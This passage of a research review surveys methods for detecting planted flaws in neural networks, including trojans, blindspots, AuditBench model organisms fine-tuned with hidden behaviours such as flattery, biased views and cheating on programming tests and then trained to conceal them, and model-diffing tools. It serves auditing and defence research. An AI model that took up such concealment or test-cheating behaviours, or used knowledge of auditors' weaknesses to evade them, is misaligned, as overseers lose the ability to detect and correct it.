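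They compared the heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity that gives identical pictures a score of 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the scores of four heatmap methods for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
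| Spurious network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious and normal networks on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

An engineer who suspects the tag can choose tagged images, and the heatmaps will highlight the tag fairly well. But they also tend to highlight it when the network doesn't use it, so they could lead her to reject a sound network.

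An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert her, even though the flaw did change them. By their own rule of thumb, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar heatmaps for spurious and normal networks. But the engineer has only one network, so she can't compare it with a normal one, and a slightly unusual heatmap of an untagged hand gives her no reason to think of tags.

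Concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes when the user listed them as concepts. When the list contained only medical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the spurious network's results from a normal one's. Like a probe, the method tests only for what the user specifies. The blurred background was hard to detect with heatmaps or concept activation even when the user knew about it.

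Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). They told only some of the participants about the possible shortcuts. Among those who had not been told, the median rating of the spurious model was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations may have caused some unease but did not lead people to reject the model. Among those who had been told, only the users of concept activation rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

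Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a toy task, they scored heatmaps of pure noise and ideal heatmaps on the same three measures. The noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for the ideal maps, and slightly higher than the ideal maps on the other two.

One proposed test trains a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a spurious network. The experiment used 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each planted signal. The classifier trained on explanations from 70 of each and was tested on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the explainer's score, and 0.5 is chance. Noise heatmaps scored 0.512 and ideal ones 0.823.

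Real explanations did well on this test. On a dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps scored between 0.987 and 1.00 for the three planted signals. They scored at least 0.984 even on images that had no planted signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would reveal the flaw.

So explanations can contain information about a flaw that people cannot see. But the classifier's search was not blind, because it had learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which had the flaw it was trained to detect, and it only reported whether that flaw was present. An engineer facing an unknown shortcut has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues did not show how someone could recognise the evidence without already knowing what the flaw was.

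### Groups of images that a classifier gets wrong

An easier version of the problem starts from the classifier's mistakes. The searcher has correctly labelled images, so they know which predictions are wrong and have to find out what those errors have in common. The goal is to find a group of images that the classifier performs poorly on and that people can describe, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain.

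In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) created 1,235 such problems from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made a group difficult by making it rare in the training data, by mislabelling many of its members, or by letting the right answer correlate with something irrelevant. Their method, also called Domino, represents each input with a network trained on pairs of inputs and text, then clusters the inputs using both these representations and the classifier's errors. It found the planted group in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It also ranks several thousand prepared phrases as possible descriptions of each cluster. On photographs, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on how the group had been made difficult. Choosing from a list that long is harder than answering a short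 multiple-choice question but easier than describing the cluster without a list.

The cause of a classifier's flaw affected how useful its own activations were for finding that flaw. On photographs, representations from other networks generally beat the faulty classifier's activations by nearly 15 points. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned to rely on an irrelevant correlate. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that such a classifier probably represents the correlate in its activations, but it may hardly represent a group it has rarely seen. A flaw that comes from something the network failed to learn may therefore be hard to find by looking inside the network.

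Eyuboglu and colleagues also recognised that a classifier trained on real data may fail on groups that nobody planted. A method that found one of these groups instead of the planted one would appear to have failed. They therefore repeated the tests with simulated classifiers, whose mistakes outside the planted group were random. This made the scores easier to interpret but left nothing unplanned for a method to discover.

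*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced *SpotCheck*, a test made of simple artificial pictures in which every flaw was planted. The classifiers were trained to detect whether a picture contained a square. To create a *blindspot*, the researchers mislabelled all the training pictures with a certain combination of features, such as a square and a circle together. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them.

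Because the list of blindspots was complete, Plumb and colleagues could count false reports as well as successes. Let $\Psi_m$ be a true blindspot and $\hat\Psi_k$ a group of images that a method reports. The report belongs to the blindspot if

$$\frac{|\hat\Psi_k \cap \Psi_m|}{|\hat\Psi_k|} \ge 0.8.$$

A method finds a blindspot if the reports that belong to it together cover at least 80% of its images. For example, "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can together count as finding "zebras". The *discovery rate* is the share of true blindspots found, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of reports that belong to no true blindspot.

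Plumb and colleagues compared three existing methods with their own, PlaneSpot, which clusters images on a two-dimensional map of the classifier's activations. They then planted blindspots in classifiers trained on real photographs.

| Method | Discovery rate, artificial pictures | False discovery rate, artificial pictures | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
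| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The rates on photographs are much lower even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5. They could not calculate a false discovery rate there, because the classifiers might also have had unplanted blindspots, so a report that matched no planted one could still have been true. The planting was also less reliable, with the classifiers learning all the intended blindspots in only 65 of 90 attempts.

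All four methods found a smaller share of the blindspots when a classifier had more of them, often because they merged several into one group. Most were also worse at finding narrowly defined blindspots. Earlier tests had mostly planted one flaw at a time, so their success rates were probably too high to apply to classifiers with several flaws.

SpotCheck became a test for later methods, including the one in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023). Plumb and colleagues also suggested a way to grade reports without a list of true blindspots. A person looks at a reported group and writes a hypothesis, such as "the classifier does badly on zebras outdoors", and the experimenters collect new pictures of that kind to check it. A correct report about an unplanted flaw would then count as a success.

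### Trojans in image classifiers

Methods that cluster a classifier's mistakes can find a flaw only if the available images reveal it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) studied flaws that ordinary test images might never reveal. They implanted 12 *trojans* in an image classifier, each of which made it give an unrelated label when a particular trigger was present. For example, one made it label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Four triggers were small patches pasted into the picture, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects.

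Casper and colleagues first tried 16 feature attribution tools under generous conditions, using pictures that already contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to mark the patch more accurately than a simple edge detector. They then tested seven tools that don't need such pictures because they generate new images designed to make the model give a chosen answer. If the trojan is strong enough, the image made for "cicada" may look something like a fork. These tools did better but still had much room for improvement, and the team built two new versions of the best one.

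The measure of success was whether the images helped participants pick the trigger from a list of eight options, which is much easier than naming an unknown trigger. A blurry shape with prongs may be enough to choose "fork" over "apple" or "donut", but might not make anyone think of forks unprompted. Someone guessing without seeing the images would be right an eighth of the time.

The tools also had a considerable advantage because they were given the wrong answer that each trojan was meant to produce. For each trojan, Casper and colleagues kept the ten best images from each tool. An auditor who did not know the target would have to do the same for all 1,000 of the classifier's possible answers and look through 10,000 images per tool, most of them showing ordinary associations. Some trojans worked only on pictures of one class, such as one that made the classifier label wallets as orangutans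 when a green star appeared. Searching for those without hints would mean considering nearly a million pairs of classes.

Casper and colleagues observed that interpretability tools had found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. They proposed trojans as a practical substitute and launched a competition based on their benchmark. By 2025, researchers were running similar tests on language models, where the planted flaw could be a habit, a preference or a hidden aim, and the answer was usually a written description.

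### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive of these tests. It consists of 56 *model organisms*, models that researchers have fine-tuned to behave in a particular way so that others can try to detect it. All 56 are versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

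Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in some models by training them on 40,000 invented documents that describe it, and in others by training them on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate it. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a more effective method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of concealment training.

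The searcher is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Its instructions say that the model it is testing has a planted behaviour that would matter in real use, and list things that do not count, such as ordinary refusals and garbled text. The agent can always chat with the model, and in most tests it has one other tool. It then submits up to ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

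| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The best tool, in which a second AI writes many varied inputs for the model | 58.0% |
| Two other tools with a second AI | 53.2% and 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second AI | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A way of steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

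SAEs helped little on any type of model. The three best tools used only the model's text, without access to its activations.

The agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, so its success rate can be much higher than the accuracy of a single guess. If the guesses were independent and equally good, each would need only about a 4% chance of being correct to produce the 35.5% success rate, since $1 - 0.957^{10} \approx 0.36$, and about an 8% chance to produce the 58.0% rate. Real guesses are neither independent nor equally good, so these percentages only illustrate the gap. Someone who had the list of 14 behaviours could submit ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without talking to the model. The agent doesn't have the list, though it may know what kinds of behaviour safety researchers tend to plant.

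### Evidence that the agent could not use

A tool can provide good evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, and they measured it by also judging the tools' outputs separately from a full investigation.

Part of the problem was that the agent used its tools badly. It left one text-based technique unused in two thirds of the runs where that technique was available. When a second AI took over writing varied inputs, the same technique became the most successful in the study.

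Other tools distracted the agent. With summaries from the other auditing agent, it recognised in 41 of 64 runs that a model defers to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 without them. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without. When it had the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often and used many of its questions to follow up ideas from them.

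The hardest step was often turning a clue into the right hypothesis. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the SAE produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check for answers written to fit the tests. The relevance of such features is obvious to someone who already knows the behaviour. An evaluation that only checks whether a tool's output matches the answer key may therefore overstate how useful the tool is for discovery.

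SAEs did help with one document-trained model, which had the milder concealment training and is sceptical of AI regulation. Ordinary chat revealed this bias in only one of 16 runs. Given SAE features about regulation and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy and identified the bias in eight runs. Three other tools did better, each succeeding in 14 or 15 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the gap between tools and agents may narrow as agents become more capable, so SAEs may later help more than they did here.

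The scoring gives no credit for a true observation about anything other than the planted behaviour. If the designers planted flattery and the agent finds that the model regularly invents legal precedents, a habit inherited from Llama, the finding earns nothing, just like a false accusation. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the original model's quirks, and that agents may report real problems beyond the planted ones. An agent scores best by ignoring such problems, so a researcher who chooses tools by their AuditBench scores will favour those that help agents ignore them.

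### Why planted behaviours may be easy to find

Success on AuditBench varied with how the models had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger kind. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. The headline figure of 58.0% therefore depends on the mixture of models as well as the tool. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that has developed an unwanted behaviour without being deliberately trained to have it.

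Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a reason to think that many planted behaviours are unusually easy to find. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 random web texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For each of the first five word positions $j$, they took the average difference at a middle layer:

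$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\big).$$

Averaging across texts tends to cancel changes that depend on the particular text and leave a change that is always present. Minder and colleagues translated the remaining difference into words, and also strengthened it while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated questions. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes, and its difference produced words such as "culinary" and answers that resembled a baking manual. Another had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its difference still produced "cat" and "kitty".

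The tests covered 33 model organisms based on seven models. An AI agent received these results with no hint about the subject of the fine-tuning. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by learning a constant bias towards cakes, which persists on unrelated text. When they removed the average difference, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as this explanation predicts. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

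This may also explain part of the pattern in AuditBench. The conversation-trained models' data included one ordinary conversation for every demonstration, while the document-trained models' documents were all about the behaviour. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this. But if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, using the share of planted flaws found to estimate how many natural flaws an auditor misses will give too low a number.

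Diluting the training data does not defeat every tool. In August 2026, Kocher and colleagues introduced Diff Mining, which compares the two models' predictions instead of their activations. For each possible next word or word fragment $v$ after a text $x$, a language model computes a score $\ell^v(x)$, which it then converts into a probability. Diff Mining calculates

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x),$$

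notes which candidates gained most at each position, and counts how often each one appears among them. With the recommended settings, it covers the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and keeps the 100 most frequent candidates. A word can appear on this list even if the model is still very unlikely to write it. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method did at every level of dilution they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. An AI agent with their lists also described the fine-tuning more accurately.

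They then tried Diff Mining on a harder target, a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then to conceal them. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. From one pass over ordinary web text, Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" was near the top of the list, and one of the planted beliefs is that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate for the dish.

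This is a strong result for a blind search, but each word is only a clue. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" still has to discover that the planted belief concerns one particular feature of code in that programming language. Kocher and colleagues also had the full list of beliefs when they matched words to them. One hundred words and 52 beliefs make 5,200 possible pairs, so if only one pair in a thousand matched by chance, there would be about five false matches. "Chocolate" is unlikely to be a false match, but "math" and "tech" are less convincing. Some clues also depended on the choice of texts. Words for colours, which point to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared when the texts were Spanish or multilingual, and a blind auditor would have had to think of trying such texts.

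Both comparison methods can also reveal side effects of fine-tuning that nobody planted. But they need a copy of the model from before the change, which narrows the search by removing almost everything the two versions share. A company that wants to know what its latest round of training did can reasonably use this advantage. It isn't available to someone who wants to know what a model learned from its original training data, because no earlier version has already learned everything else.

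## Structure found in testbeds without being sought

Designers grade a blind search by whether it finds what they planted, but testbeds have occasionally also revealed structure that their designers never specified. Most of these finds were algorithms. Researchers trained a small network on a task whose rules they knew completely, but they couldn't tell from the rules how the network would compute its answers.

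### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known case is the modular addition network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) taught a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, training it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They wanted to explain *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later and rather suddenly, starts getting new ones right.

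Tom Lieberum, a co-author, noticed that the network's internals were surprisingly periodic. Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm, with much manual effort. A Fourier transform showed that only six of 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the vectors for the input numbers. Later parts of the network used five of those six.

For modulus $P$, frequency $k$ places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The network stores the point's coordinates, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. It then combines the two points. If their coordinates are $(x_a, y_a)$ and $(x_b, y_b)$, the new point is

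$$(x_a x_b - y_a y_b,\ \ y_a x_b + x_a y_b).$$

By the standard trigonometric identities for adding angles, this point lies on the same circle at the angle $w_k(a+b)$.

Finally, it scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder, and adds up the scores across frequencies.

For example, $3 + 4$ modulo 5 is 2. With $k = 1$, each step around the circle is 72 degrees, so 3 lies at 216 degrees, with coordinates $(-0.809, -0.588)$, and 4 lies at 288 degrees, with coordinates $(0.309, -0.951)$. The formula gives $(-0.809, 0.588)$, which is the position of 2, at 144 degrees. With $k = 2$, each step is 144 degrees. The scores are as follows.

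| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from $k = 1$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score from $k = 2$ | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the correct answer leads by only 0.69. Adding the second raises the lead to 2.5, because the two sets of waves line up only at the correct answer.

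Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of such waves at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any of the five from the outputs made the network's predictions considerably worse, whereas removing everything else reduced its loss, the error that training minimises, by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network relies on those frequencies, but weaker evidence about how it gets from the two input points to the final score, because another method could use the same frequencies.

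### A rival method for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found such a method in *The Clock and the Pizza*, a separate study from *Pando*, whose first author is also named Zhong. They gave the algorithm described above the name "Clock" and asked whether similar networks always learn it. Working modulo 59, they compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they held constant. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, and the Clock needs it to multiply the coordinates of the two inputs.

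The fixed-attention network differed from the Clock in two ways. Small changes to either input had almost the same effect on its scores (99% similarity, compared with 33% for the standard network), whereas the Clock's formula generally makes these effects different. The network's score for the correct answer also depended on $a - b$, while the Clock's does not.

The alternative they worked out, the Pizza, averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, at

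$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, except that the first cosine may be negative and turn the point around. Taking absolute values solves this problem, and ordinary neurons can do that without any help from attention. The final score is roughly

$$\Big|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

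The sums $1+1$, $3+4$ and $0+2$ all equal 2 modulo 5. With $k = 1$, the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in all three cases. The Pizza gives it scores of 1, 0.81 and 0.31. The last score is low because 0 and 2 lie far apart on the circle, so their average falls near the centre, where its direction is hard to read.

To test the formulas, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network and deleted the others. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs, and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. With one circle, the network failed at particular values of $a - b$, as the Pizza formula predicts.

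Only about a third of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used a line or a twisting three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of these other shapes for later.

Even the division into Clock and Pizza is now in doubt. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to divide by, so the network uses looser groups, made of numbers that lie close together on one of its circles. Each circle's frequency rules out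 some answers. They proved that the number of frequencies needed to make the correct answer stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

In December 2025, many of the same researchers published *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and, in each network, analysed all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency as a group. If the 2023 account was right, the two networks should have produced different shapes. Both produced the filled disc associated with the Pizza, with two directions explaining more than 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

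This revision keeps the frequencies and the circles, and mainly changes the step between them and the final score. The original experiments could not have identified that step by removing frequencies, because both algorithms use the same ones. The newer account may also need revision, because Zhong and colleagues measured real differences between the two networks' outputs that a shared shape in the first layer does not by itself explain.

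In modular multiplication, as with "mine or theirs" in Othello, a simple structure looked complicated because analysts described it in the wrong terms. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, and did not attempt a full explanation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent complexity to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter. The network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for instance, the powers of 2 are $2^0 = 1$, $2^1 = 2$, $2^2 = 4$ and $2^3 = 3$. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so the answer is $2^5 = 2^1 = 2$.

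### Three accounts of the same shuffles

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and shuffling them twice has the same effect as one of these rearrangements. Mathematicians call each rearrangement a permutation and the rule for combining them group multiplication. The order matters, since swapping two cards and then reversing the deck may give a different result from reversing the deck first.

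Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine permutations and explained them by generalising the modular addition algorithm. Each permutation $a$ can be represented by a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices combines the permutations, giving $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by the sum of the diagonal entries of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. That sum is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

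Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence. Scores calculated from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the main network's outputs. The input and output weights consisted almost entirely of patterns from the same two sets. The researchers also reported finding the product $\rho(ab)$ in the neurons' activations. Finally, removing the parts the algorithm needs ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did not harm it.

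Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. They too saw early on that the network's weights matched a few sets of matrices, but a histogram of one neuron's inputs changed their minds. The inputs took only a few distinct values, and all the permutations with the same value formed a *coset*, such as the set of all shuffles that move card 1 to place 5.

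A neuron can detect this coset by adding two numbers. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to place $m$, and the second moves whatever is in place $n$ to place 5. Card 1 ends up in place 5 only if $m = n$. The neuron might assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible places, and add the value for $m$ to the negative of the value for $n$. The total is zero exactly when $m = n$, so any other total rules out every answer that puts card 1 in place 5. By repeating this test for all 25 combinations of card and place, the network can narrow the 120 possible answers down to one.

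Permutations of five cards have 156 subgroups, so Stander and colleagues could compare every neuron with the cosets of every subgroup. They trained 128 networks on five cards and another 100 on six. More than 99% of the neurons matched some coset better than chance would explain, most of them almost perfectly. When they removed the neurons that did not match, 126 of the 128 five-card networks lost no accuracy.

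Stander and colleagues also tested the account with interventions. An ordinary neuron outputs zero whenever its total is negative, so it misses half the cases in which $m$ and $n$ differ. They replaced this rule with the absolute value, which should make each neuron a better detector. The networks stayed at 100% accuracy and their loss fell. Reversing the sign of only one shuffle's values, which should stop the totals from cancelling, reduced accuracy to zero. Reversing the signs for both shuffles changed nothing, as predicted.

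Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits a coset account equally well. For example, the number of cosets that two permutations share correlates with the scores calculated from the matrices. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. With four cards, for instance, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle moves the corners the same way it moves the cards. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of these vectors.

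This also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The first set needs only five vectors, and so at least $5^2 = 25$ neurons, while the other needs ten vectors, and so at least $10^2 = 100$ neurons.

Wu and colleagues checked explanations unusually strictly, with a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the program usually cannot guarantee much. They trained 100 networks on five cards. The program could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% for any of them using the coset account. With Wu and colleagues' own account, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as trying every input, but it still guaranteed nothing for roughly half. They say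 they understand only about half of the networks they examined.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false, since the program may have allowed for worse errors than the network makes. But when Wu and colleagues investigated the failures, they found networks that differed from their account in specific ways, such as missing some of the pairs of vectors.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results supported it less than they seemed to. Researchers who knew the right answer to every input, had access to all the weights and ran causal checks still published a structure that later work had to correct or complete. Such mistakes would be harder to notice in a language model, because nobody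 has a full description of its task.

### Othello again

In their Othello paper, Nanda and colleagues reported two surprises besides the "mine or theirs" encoding. One was that the network represents which discs have just changed colour. They trained a linear probe to tell these *flipped* discs from the others, and its F1 score rose from 75 out of 100 at the input to 97 in a late layer. Then they subtracted the probe's direction for a disc that had just flipped and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. This edit reduced errors from 1.69 per position to 0.49, so the network uses this information, though the edit worked less well than changing the board directly.

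Nanda and colleagues call this encoding unexpected. A program that updates the board after each move would naturally calculate which discs to flip, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat such an update for every move of a long game. Even if the finding was a surprise, the variable was anticipated structure, because the analysts had to think of flipped discs and label them before training the probe.

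Nanda and colleagues found the other surprise while testing a prediction. If the network first computes the board state and then uses it to choose moves, the board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. For each position, they identified the first layer from which linear probes could read all 64 squares correctly, and the first layer whose top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, halfway through a game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

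The analysts suggest that the network also has shortcuts. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict legal moves from which squares are empty and a little information about their neighbours. It still used its representation of the board at that stage, because editing the representation changed the predictions as expected, with an average of only 0.11 errors. Nobody had labelled a shortcut in advance. The analysts noticed that one might exist because the order of the layers contradicted their account, but they did not identify it.

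In a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Jennifer Lin and three colleagues examined how the network works. A bag of heuristics is a large collection of simple local rules, rather than one compact procedure for the whole board. According to Cao and colleagues, the post describes a neuron in an early layer that responds after a move that traps discs and updates the network's representation of the board to flip them. They also say that the network promotes legal moves gradually, over many layers. This fits Nanda and colleagues' suspicion that the network uses shortcuts. It also shows that a network can represent the board accurately without calculating it as a person or a short program would, which the board probes could not have revealed.

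### A surprising shape that theory predicted

Some results look like discoveries although the researchers knew what they were looking for. One concerns networks trained on the output of a *hidden Markov process*, a random source that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can keep a list of probabilities $\eta$ for the hidden states. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the source emits $x$ and moves from state $i$ to state $j$. After seeing $x$, the observer updates the list to

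$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities add up to one. With three hidden states, each possible list is a point in a triangle. For some sources, including one called Mess3, the points that can arise form a fractal pattern.

Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on such sources. According to Cao and colleagues, the networks represent these probabilities linearly in their activations, so a linear map can recover the fractal. The theory had predicted this shape, although few people would expect to find a fractal in a network that had learned only to predict the next symbol. The formula above gives the right point for every sequence before anyone looks at the activations, so fitting a map to those points is similar to training a probe with labels.

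It is a borderline case because the prediction was so specific and far from obvious. An analyst who found the triangle and its pattern in the activations without first calculating the probabilities would not have anticipated the structure. Cao and colleagues also mention later work on how the networks build each point, which found that attention adds a small correction for every earlier symbol. The formula doesn't determine this algorithm, because the formula updates the whole list one symbol at a time.

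### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model to plant one behaviour often changes others. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared fine-tuned language models with the originals using only their replies to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. One method has a language model list the differences between each pair of replies, then groups and summarises them. The other has a separate model read all the replies, then looks for SAE features that are active more often on one model's replies. Both produce hypotheses such as "the fine-tuned model gives more dangerous advice".

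To grade a hypothesis, a language model acting as a judge looked at replies to 500 new prompts. For each pair of replies, it recorded $J = 1$ if the behaviour was stronger in the model that the hypothesis named, $J = -1$ if it was stronger in the other, and $J = 0$ if the hypothesis did not apply. The first two measures are

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } J \neq 0}{\text{number of prompts}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number with } J = 1}{\text{number with } J \neq 0}.$$

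Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy in one number, the share of prompts with $J = 1$ minus the share with $J = -1$. This equals frequency times $(2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$. A rare but reliable difference, which appears in 3.4% of cases and always in the right model, scores 0.034. A behaviour that appears in every case but points to the right model only 51.7% of the time gets the same score, although it is hardly a difference at all.

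Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting and how abstract it was. A hypothesis can be too narrow to be useful, such as "uses the vertical bar more often", or too vague, such as "gives better responses". These ratings are subjective, and Kempf and colleagues trust them only for ranking hypotheses against one another.

The first model was a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice to make it harmful more broadly. Both methods detected the harmful advice. One hypothesis about it had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. The method based on a language model also reported that the fine-tuned model's replies were far shorter. When Kempf and colleagues measured them, the average had dropped from 495.8 tokens (words or parts of words) to 68.1. The same method reported that the fine-tuned model made more factual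 errors.

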